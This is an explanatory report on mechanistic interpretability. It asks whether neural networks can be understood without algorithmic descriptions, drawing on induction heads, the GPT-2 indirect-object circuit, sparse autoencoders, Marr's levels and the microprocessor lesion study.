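# Can neural networks be understood without abstract descriptions of what they compute?

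## The question and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts and how they cause its outputs. The field exists because developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but don't write its inner workings by hand. Training sets the network's weights, which can be billions of numbers. Developers can observe the joint effect of these numbers but usually cannot explain it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared mechanistic interpretability to trying to turn a compiled binary back into readable source code.

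An *abstract computational description* of a neural network says what the network computes, or by what steps, and leaves out the particular weights and activations. Source code is similarly more abstract than the binary, because it names variables and steps but leaves out which processor register holds what. People who study neural networks disagree about whether they need such a description. Some researchers and philosophers hold that the parts that interpretability researchers find explain nothing until somebody describes them as steps of an algorithm. Others reply that the parts already are an abstract description, that a large network may have no short algorithm to find, or that the field can reach its practical goals without an abstract description.

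### A transformer in outline

Most current language models are transformers. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To compute these scores, it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. The vector begins as an embedding, a learned code for the token, and each layer of the network adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. A last step, the unembedding, converts the final vector into the scores. The model's *activations* are the values of these vectors and other internal quantities for a given input. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

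A layer has two components. Its attention heads move information between positions. For the current position a head computes a vector called a query, and for that position and every earlier one it computes a key. The better a key matches the query, the more the head draws on that position, or "attends" to it. The head then adds a transformed copy of what it found there to the current position's vector. Where a head attends and what it copies depend on separate sets of weights, a fact that makes heads much easier to analyse. The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position alone: it spreads the vector over a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a normalisation step,

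$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask what each component put in.

Elhage and colleagues started with the smallest transformers and added layers. A transformer with no layers predicts the next token only from the current one, so it can learn little more than that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one layer of attention, earlier tokens can also affect the prediction. Transformers with two layers of attention develop a mechanism that the smaller ones lack.

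### The induction head

Suppose a text contains "Captain Ahab" and, a page later, "Captain" again. A good guess for the next word is "Ahab", even if the model never met the name in training. The general pattern is A B ... A, and the continuation is B. Two attention heads in different layers produce it together:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and writes that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at "Ahab" now carries the mark "preceded by Captain".
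2. At the second "Captain", a head in a later layer has a query that matches any position marked "preceded by Captain". It attends to "Ahab", copies that token's identity and so raises the score of "Ahab" as the next token.

The second head is the *induction head*. The mechanism needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A share no information at the start. The first head has to mark B with its predecessor before the induction head can search for that mark.

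The pair is a small *circuit*, a set of connected parts of a network that together produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the whole computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that the rule holds whatever A and B are, so the heads do not use a stored table of word pairs. They therefore test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and its output raises that token's score. They define the heads by behavior alone because the weights become very hard to analyze in larger models. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical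 Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the part of the vector that the earlier head writes to with a variable in a computer program, because one head stores a value there, another reads it later, and the procedure is the same for every value.

The two-step account above is correct for one route to copying, but large models have at least two. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found another kind of induction head that copies whole words or names instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

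### Intervention as the test of a causal claim

Seeing an attention head attend to the right place shows only a correlation. So does the success of a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner explain that a probe may succeed by reading information that the network never uses. To show that a part causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the part and see whether the behaviour changes.

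The crudest change is ablation, which switches a part off. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of induction heads to zero while the models predicted synthetic sequences from context. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights). In a model with 3 billion, it fell sharply but stayed above chance. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random, and accuracy barely changed. They needed this control because damage almost anywhere in a model might reduce accuracy.

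Activation patching is a finer-grained method. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The experimenter saves the activations from that run, then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" and swaps in one saved activation. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the answer depends on information in that activation. The swap is also called an *interchange intervention*, and it is the basic operation of causal abstraction, a theory of when a network counts as implementing an algorithm.

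Evidence of this kind is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads to support the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models is correlational.

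### Features, and the tools that find them

Attention heads were convenient parts for describing the induction circuit. Individual neurons are mostly poor parts, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more properties than its vectors have dimensions, so the properties have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties of the input or of the model's state that the network encodes, usually as directions in its activations. For example, a feature could be "this text is in French".

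The main tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. From $h$ it computes a list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and from $z$ a reconstruction $\hat h$. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

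in which the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The autoencoder supplies directions without names. People, or other language models, then examine the inputs on which a feature is strong and propose a label. Barez and colleagues advise treating the result as one valid approximate decomposition, since other dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations equally well.

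A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network but does not show how the network reached it. A *transcoder* is a sparse substitute for a network layer, usually an MLP, that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. By replacing the MLPs with transcoders, a researcher can trace which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. The resulting diagram is called an *attribution graph*.

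To make the substitute model behind these graphs match the original exactly on a prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns from the original run and add a correction for the remaining error. When an 18-layer model ran on the transcoders' output instead, Barez and colleagues report, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information passed through the attention heads but doesn't explain why they attended where they did, which is most of what needs explaining in an induction circuit.

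### Three levels of description

Features and circuits are parts of a neural network, and the dispute is about the level at which one has to describe them. Most writers on it borrow a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and used a cash register as his example.

The *computational level* describes what function the machine computes and why that function suits the task. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them together, and a returned item cancels its price. Those conditions pick out addition and rule out, say, multiplication. The *algorithmic level* describes the representations and the steps. The register might hold numbers as decimal digits, add them column by column from the right,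 and carry when a column passes nine. A machine that used binary digits would compute the same function by different steps. The *implementation level* describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, such as the gears of an old register or the transistors of a new one. A child with a pencil can carry out the same algorithm without gears or transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since one function has many algorithms and one algorithm can run on many devices.

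In this report, the implementation level of a network is the weights and activations that carry out the steps, whatever hardware they run on. The induction head has a description at each of the three levels. It predicts that a sequence seen earlier will continue as it did before, which suits the task because texts repeat themselves. It does so by marking each token with the one before it, searching for the mark and copying. At the implementation level, certain weight matrices in two particular heads, with the activations they produce, do the marking and copying. Only the first two of these are abstract computational descriptions.

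Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability as a whole at the algorithmic level. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly describe networks' weights as implementing "neural algorithms", with different parts of the network having learned different steps. A typical list of features and edges is much less clearly an algorithm than the induction head is.

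### What would count as success

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. That is a workable definition for engineers, but it runs together things that may have different requirements. Four aims are worth keeping apart:

- **Prediction:** saying what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
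- **Control:** changing a behaviour on purpose, without breaking others.
- **Assurance:** having good grounds to believe that a network lacks some dangerous capability or hidden goal. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.
- **Human understanding:** a person's grasp of how the network does what it does, and why that works.

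Understanding a network takes more than predicting its output. Anyone with a copy of the network can predict its output on a given input by running it, and may still not understand how it produces that output.

Control is also distinct from the rest. Barez and colleagues discuss work that found a single direction in a model's activations which pushes the model towards or away from refusing requests. They add that this direction may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal, so researchers can control the behaviour without fully explaining it. They also warn that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and still fail to steer the behaviour reliably. The field is partly divided between researchers who pursue safety tools that don't require a complete account of the model and those who still seek one.

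The claim that interpretability needs abstract computational descriptions therefore comes in three strengths.

- **Strong:** without such a description, interpretability cannot succeed at any of its aims.
- **Middle:** some of the aims are out of reach without one, and others are not.
- **Weak:** no aim strictly requires one, but having one helps.

One clear success at any aim without an abstract description is enough to refute the strong claim. The middle claim is a family of claims, because anyone who holds it has to say which aims need the description and why. Few people would deny the weak claim, and the interesting question is how much the description helps and how much work it requires. The answer may well differ by aim. An engineer who wants to suppress one behaviour can try a change, measure the result and keep whatever works. But trial and error cannot provide assurance that a network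 will never do a certain thing, because that assurance has to cover inputs that nobody will ever test.

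## Whether features and circuits are already described as algorithms

Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels mechanistic interpretability works at. Millière and Buckner place it at the algorithmic level because they see a circuit as a chain of operations that turns some features into others. Describing such a chain traces the flow of information without engineering details, and supports predictions about the effects of changing the input or a component. Holtzman and Tan (2025) place the field lower. Their paper, *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defends studying language models through their inputs and outputs. They write that mechanistic interpretability "shines at the implementation level", where it shows how particular patterns of weights and activations realise particular functions. In their view, careful experiments with prompts do best at the computational level, and the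 two approaches meet at the algorithmic level.

Part of this disagreement is about words. People who define a network's implementation as the chips it runs on will already count its weights as part of the algorithm. Holtzman and Tan count the weights as implementation, but this fits poorly with their main example, a set of small transformers trained on modular addition, because they credit the researchers who studied those transformers with recovering the algorithm.

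*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". This definition states a goal and can't show that any result meets it. The survey separately defines a circuit as a subgraph, made up of some of the network's nodes and the weighted connections between them, and this definition doesn't require steps or variables. It also observes that most current research addresses only fragments of the goal, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit. The field seems to aim at the algorithmic level, but one has to check each result to see whether it gets there.

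### The circuit for indirect object identification

A good result to check is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022), an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the circuit as a test case. The task is to continue sentences like "Once Mary and John had walked to the shop, John handed a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject.

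The model scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. This comparison covers only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model was 79.7% accurate on the paper's own prompts.

Three steps are enough to solve the task, and Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries them out:

1. Find all the names (Mary, John, John).
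2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output and found 26 attention heads, which it sorted into seven classes. Its main tool was path patching, a selective form of activation patching. Path patching replaces what a head sends along chosen routes with what it would have sent on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and leaves its other routes unchanged.

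At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* get the same information in their usual two steps, which begin with *previous token heads* marking each word with the one before it. At the final word, "to", the *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass this information to the *name mover heads*. The name movers then attend less to either "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" into the prediction.

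Two classes complicate this picture. *Negative name mover heads* push the score of "Mary" down. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is hedging, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake. *Backup name mover heads* do not normally supply the answer but take over when researchers disable the name movers.

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for using the margin between the two names' scores, which averages 3.56 in the full model. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names, 87% of the margin remained. They left the MLPs in place for this test. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The three steps therefore describe what the heads do, but not what the MLPs contribute.

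### The same circuit without role names

Names like "name mover" mix a report of measurements with a claim about purpose. Here is part of the account with the measurements only, using the heads' numbers (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9):

> Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend from the last position to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Patching the route from these heads to the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 makes those three heads attend more to the first "John" and shrinks the margin. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend from the last position to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. Patching their route to the output also shrinks the margin. Patching the route from 10.7 or 11.10 to the output widens it.

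An engineer could use this paragraph to find which heads to disable in order to weaken the behaviour, and anyone with the model can repeat the measurements.

Unlike the paragraph, the three-step algorithm gives a reason to expect a particular result on a new kind of sentence. If the model finds the answer by removing repeated names, then repeating the indirect object should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, this happened in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

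The experiment also shows a case where the algorithm does not describe the model accurately. When both names are repeated, step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output, yet the model still assigned "Mary" the higher probability about three times in four. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the model handles these sentences. They also concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

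Without role names, it is also hard to say that two heads do the same thing. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads began to supply the answer. In the numbers-only version, we can report that certain heads affect the output more after the three are disabled. To explain why the margin fell so little, we also have to say that these heads took over and did the same job as the disabled ones.

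Both versions are abstract in the minimal sense that neither lists the weights. But the numbers-only version is closer to a wiring diagram with effect sizes. It becomes an algorithm when researchers assign a role to each group of heads and show that the roles fit together. In this case, then, identifying the subgraph does not yet describe the circuit as an algorithm, but Wang and colleagues' full account does.

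### Information, causal relevance and causal role

If the role names do that much work, they need evidence of their own. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate three claims about a part of a network that are easy to run together:

- **Information:** the state of the part carries information about something, such as which name occurred twice.
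- **Causal relevance:** changing the part changes the behaviour.
- **Causal role:** the part performs a particular operation in producing the behaviour.

A successful probe supports only the claim about information, because the network may never use what the probe reads.

An ablation supports the claim about causal relevance. To see why it can't establish a causal role, consider what it measures. If $F(M)$ is the average margin of the model and $M \setminus h$ is the model without head $h$, the ablation gives

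$$\Delta_h = F(M) - F(M \setminus h)$$

This is a single number, but a role describes a function, meaning what the head contributes given what it receives. Many different functions would produce the same number when removed. In the circuit above, interfering with the S-inhibition heads shrinks the margin, and so does interfering with the route from the name movers to the output. Yet the name movers write the answer, while the S-inhibition heads only steer attention away from the wrong name, and the size of the drop doesn't distinguish these roles.

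The rest of the system also reacts to the damage. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song at once, but permanent damage to the region causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream regions, which makes the silenced region's role look larger than it is. In language models, later components often compensate for the damage, which instead hides the damaged part's contribution. Someone who saw only the 5% drop after the loss of the name movers might conclude that they hardly matter.

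Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a part performs, then work out which later quantities should change under a given intervention and which should stay the same. One of the experiments on the GPT-2 circuit has this form. Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate token heads and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. They first replaced these heads' output with output that carried altered information about position, and the margin fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. They then took the replacement from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, and the effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. These two swaps are interchange interventions, and they separate the effect of position from the effect of the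 name. Switching the heads off would not have done so, because it would have removed both kinds of information together.

Other roles in the circuit have weaker support. Wang and colleagues list checks they didn't have time to do, including whether the weights of the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens. A reader who sees seven names in one diagram could easily assume that all seven have the same kind of evidence.

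### Names that assume what they should show

AI researchers have long had this problem. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked colleagues who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples. People may credit a program with understanding because one of its procedures is called UNDERSTAND, but the name is no evidence that the program understands anything. Paine (2009), in a blog post also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed.

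The people he criticised had written their own code, and a sceptic could read it. Nobody wrote the parts of a trained network, so a part's name may be the only description a reader has. "Induction head" is a mild example of how such a name can mislead. These heads are named for copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but in the GPT-2 circuit their output carries information about position. Wang and colleagues found this by testing what the heads passed on instead of relying on the name.

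A worse case appears in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which prints an explanation of the circuit by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5 lists several of the heads and their roles, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. It also describes head 10.7, a negative name mover, as a "subject suppressor" that lowers the score of the repeated name. Negative name movers actually suppress the indirect object, which is the correct answer, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) explains. GPT-5's description matches what one might guess a useful head called a negative name mover would do.

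The measurements refute GPT-5's version. If head 10.7 suppressed "John", patching its route to the output would raise the score for "John" and shrink the margin in favour of "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the margin grew. The best reply to McDermott's warning is that a role name does no harm if someone has worked out what it implies and tested those implications by intervention. A network allows far more of these interventions than a brain does.

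A head's name can also improve. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls head 10.7 a copy-suppression head, a name from later work by McDougall and colleagues. The new name implies that the head lowers the score of a word the model is about to copy from earlier in the text, whether or not the word is a person's name. This is a bolder description than "negative name mover" because it applies to ordinary text as well as sentences about Mary and John.

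Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, raise an objection that this reply only partly answers. They discuss Anthropic's attribution graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To make the graph readable, Anthropic's researchers grouped features by hand into "supernodes" with labels such as "capital" and "say a capital". Pafla and colleagues object that people supply these categories and may then mistake them for something they discovered in the model. The researchers chose which features belonged to each supernode as well as what to call it.

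Still, a hand-made group can fail a test. Suppose someone swaps the group labelled "Texas" for the matching group for another state. If the answer doesn't change to that state's capital, the label is wrong. If it does, the group corresponds to something the model uses, though a different grouping of the features might also have passed. Pafla and colleagues also point out that the method gave interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts, and choosing different labels would not fix that.

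### What each vocabulary commits its user to

Programming terms are the most specific about steps. The word "variable", for example, implies a stored value and a later step that reads it, as in the induction circuit. Such steps can be written exactly in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), because its operations match the parts of a transformer. Its *select* operation compares positions and marks the ones that match, as queries and keys do. *Aggregate* collects values from the marked positions, as a head does when it copies. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does.

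A program can find the repeated name in the example sentence with one select and one aggregate. For each name, the select marks the earlier positions that hold the same name, and the aggregate collects those positions. The program has to specify names because "to" also occurs twice in the sentence. A second round of select and aggregate carries the result to the last word, and a third copies the remaining name. The three rounds correspond to the duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads, respectively.

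Millière and Buckner report that software can compile RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers have also trained transformers under constraints that let them convert the finished weights back into readable code. An algorithmic description of those models is correct by construction, but a description of an ordinary model isn't guaranteed to be, and the program for GPT-2 small would be wrong in places. In RASP a position either matches or doesn't, whereas the name movers put on average only 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The program also has no role for heads that push against the correct answer. The advantage of a description in programming terms is that anyone can test it by running the program and the network on the same new sentence and comparing the results.

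Geometric terms such as "direction" and "subspace" are less informative about the steps of a computation. Holtzman and Tan regard geometry as the field's usual language, but they think its precision limits where the terms apply, because researchers must define every term in full. Millière and Buckner illustrate how to test a geometric claim with work by Ravfogel and colleagues on BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted simple classifiers that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside it, which gave them directions in the model's activations. They then used these directions to push the model's representation of a missing verb towards one side or the other. If the model uses the directions to make a verb agree with its subject across a clause, one push should cause more errors and the opposite push should cause fewer. This prediction is harder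 to satisfy by accident than a prediction that damaging the model will make it perform worse. But even if the prediction holds, nobody has yet described how the model gets from the direction to the right verb. Some geometric accounts, such as those of how models count characters, do describe the operation as well.

McDermott's warning applies most directly to psychological terms. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to justify the word "understanding" by tying it to internal structure. They say a model understands a concept when it has a feature that unites the concept's many appearances. It understands the state of the world when it has learned factual connections between features, and it understands a principle when a compact circuit replaces memorised cases.

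Their main example of a concept is a feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It responds at full strength only to that bridge, so the labels "bridge" and "famous landmark" are too broad. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model's output described the model as the Golden Gate Bridge.

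Any of these tests could have failed, so "understanding" in this sense is an empirical claim. The last test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it establishes causal relevance only by showing that the feature can drive the output when someone forces it far beyond its normal range, and this leaves open what the feature does when a user asks an ordinary question about San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model can have such structures and also rely on shallow rules of thumb, so evidence of understanding in one mechanism doesn't extend to the whole model.

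The word "planning" likewise implies that the model represents an outcome before it produces the steps that lead there, and that this representation shapes the steps. A researcher can test this by changing the represented outcome early and checking whether the words leading up to it change to suit it. If only the last word changes, "planning" was the wrong name. "Global workspace", a term from theories of consciousness, implies a store of limited capacity whose contents are available to many specialised processes. In a transformer, wide availability is weak evidence for such a store, because every later layer can read the residual stream. The informative test would be whether items compete for the limited capacity. Neither experiment would provide evidence about whether the model has intentions or experiences, though many readers will take the words to suggest that it does.

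Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, would rather coin new words. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently, so a familiar word for a model's concept is likely to mislead. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit OpenAI found in 2017 whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept *sentiment* with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They argue that a longer description in ordinary words would not do, because people need short words to build on. It would be hard to talk about houseboats, for example, if we had to describe a house each time.

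They also teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only its embedding, on pairs of better and worse responses. Gemma, a Google model, never met their length limits when they asked in plain English, but it met them much more often when they used the new word. Another word made its answers more varied. When asked for a number from 1 to 9, the unmodified model gave 5 and 7 so often that even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen target only about 20% of the time. The new word raised that chance substantially.

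Both of these words communicate a human concept to the model. Hewitt and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, training a word on responses that Gemma itself had rated highly. When asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma produced answers it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the reverse.

They count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as an instruction that the model then follows. The proposal is testable because a word fails if it gives people no control over the model. But a word can pass this test without anyone knowing which parts of the network respond to it or what they do, and Hewitt and colleagues agree that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. Their experiments also don't test whether new labels make researchers less prone to see human traits in a model.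 A new word avoids the misleading associations of an old one, but using a new word instead of "name mover" would also have removed the description that researchers used to decide what to test.

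## The argument that explanation needs abstraction

In GPT-2 small, the three-step algorithm gave Wang and colleagues a reason to expect errors when a sentence repeats the indirect object, and the list of measurements gave them none. This could be a peculiarity of one circuit. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers think that it follows from what an explanation is. Their reasoning has four steps:

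1. To explain a system's behaviour is to say how the behaviour would have differed if things had been different.
2. A list of low-level details, such as a network's weights and activations, answers such questions only one case at a time.
3. Only variables defined by their role in a computation capture the differences that matter to the behaviour, and so answer such questions in general.
4. An explanation of the behaviour therefore needs such variables.

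The conclusion is about explanation, so it applies directly to human understanding, but it applies to prediction, control and assurance only if those aims require an explanation. The argument also depends on the word "only" in the third premise, because without it computational variables would be one way among others to explain a network.

### Explaining as answering what-if questions

The first premise comes from interventionism, an account of causation associated with the philosopher James Woodward. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the best way to understand a causal relationship is to ask what would change if someone manipulated parts of the system.

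A description can be accurate and useful without meeting this standard. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which may only predict a phenomenon, and explanatory models, which identify the parts, activities and organisation that produce it. A table of GPT-2's answers to 100,000 sentences would be a phenomenal model, but nobody could use it to work out what GPT-2 would answer if a particular attention head were switched off.

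Philosophers have not settled the long-standing debate over what makes an explanation good (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026, *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*). Some explanations cite a law, for example that a rod expanded because all metals expand when heated. Others cite a purpose, for example that the heart exists to pump blood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give both examples and exclude both kinds from mechanistic interpretability. They define the field as looking for falsifiable explanations that trace a causal process, without gaps, through real components of the model. Interpretability researchers already test their claims by intervention, so few are likely to reject the first premise.

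### The peg and the trace

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known illustration of the second premise in 1975. A rigid board has two holes, a circle one inch across and a square one inch on each side. A rigid square peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide, passes through the square hole but not through the round one. In principle, a physicist could list the positions of all the atoms and derive from the laws of physics that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought that this derivation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. A good explanation mentions only the shapes, the sizes and the fact that both objects are rigid.

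The two accounts differ most when someone asks about other pegs. A square of side $s$ has a diagonal of $s\sqrt{2}$, so a square peg goes straight through a round hole of diameter $d$ only if

$$s\sqrt{2} \le d$$

Putnam's peg has a diagonal of about 1.33 inches, which is too long for a one-inch hole. The widest square peg that would fit is about 0.71 inches across. Comparing the diagonal with the hole's diameter works for both steel and wooden pegs, whereas a physicist using the atomic derivation would have to start again for a slightly narrower peg.

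The atomic derivation has a close counterpart in neural networks. For any input $x$, one can write down a trace, the complete record of the calculation that leads to the output $f(x)$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this trace is a formal proof that the network gives that output, but they consider it a poor explanation in most cases because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Renaming its parts doesn't make it a better explanation. One can always call a network's vectors its "representations" and its whole calculation its "algorithm", but Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, regard this as a trivial use of Marr's levels.

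One reply is that a researcher can answer any what-if question exactly, though only one at a time, by changing the input or an activation and rerunning the network. A defender of the argument then has to explain why that isn't enough.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that understanding involves compression. Because a pendulum moves regularly, its equation and starting conditions can replace a long record of its positions. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Their answer makes the second premise plausible, but it also makes explanation depend on whether the network's behaviour is regular enough to compress. If it isn't, as some researchers suspect of large models, there may be no explanation of this kind.

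### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete low-level data would lead researchers to an explanation. They applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

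Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and could not take a player's input.

They could compare their findings with a known explanation of how the processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores inside the processor. An arithmetic unit then does the addition with adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

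For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Someone who didn't know how the chip works might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because the transistors help carry out simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) made a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that the ones with no picture all have damaged video cards, so she learns that the card is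 necessary for a picture, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

The other methods found real patterns that were hard to interpret. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five that Jonas and Kording display are not directly related to that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms similar to those of brain regions, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method tested whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

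Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six components. Some components closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the processor, but finding them didn't reveal the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions, or the hierarchy of adders and gates.

### What carries over to networks with full access

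Jonas and Kording could measure and change anything on the simulated chip, much as researchers can with a network whose weights they have, so poor access did not cause these failures. But their only intervention was lesioning, and their other methods relied on the wiring or on recorded activity. They never copied a state from one run into another, which is what activation patching does.

They also had little control over what the chip was computing, since even starting a game involves many different operations. They write that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled the exact code the processor was running. Interpretability researchers have something close to this control because they can compare two prompts that differ by a single name.

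The experiment is therefore most worrying for interpretability methods like the ones it tested, such as switching off single neurons or labelling a neuron by the inputs that excite it. A sparse autoencoder's features raise a similar worry to the six components until someone intervenes on them. The worry applies less to the study of the GPT-2 circuit, because Wang and colleagues tested what certain heads pass on by swapping in other states.

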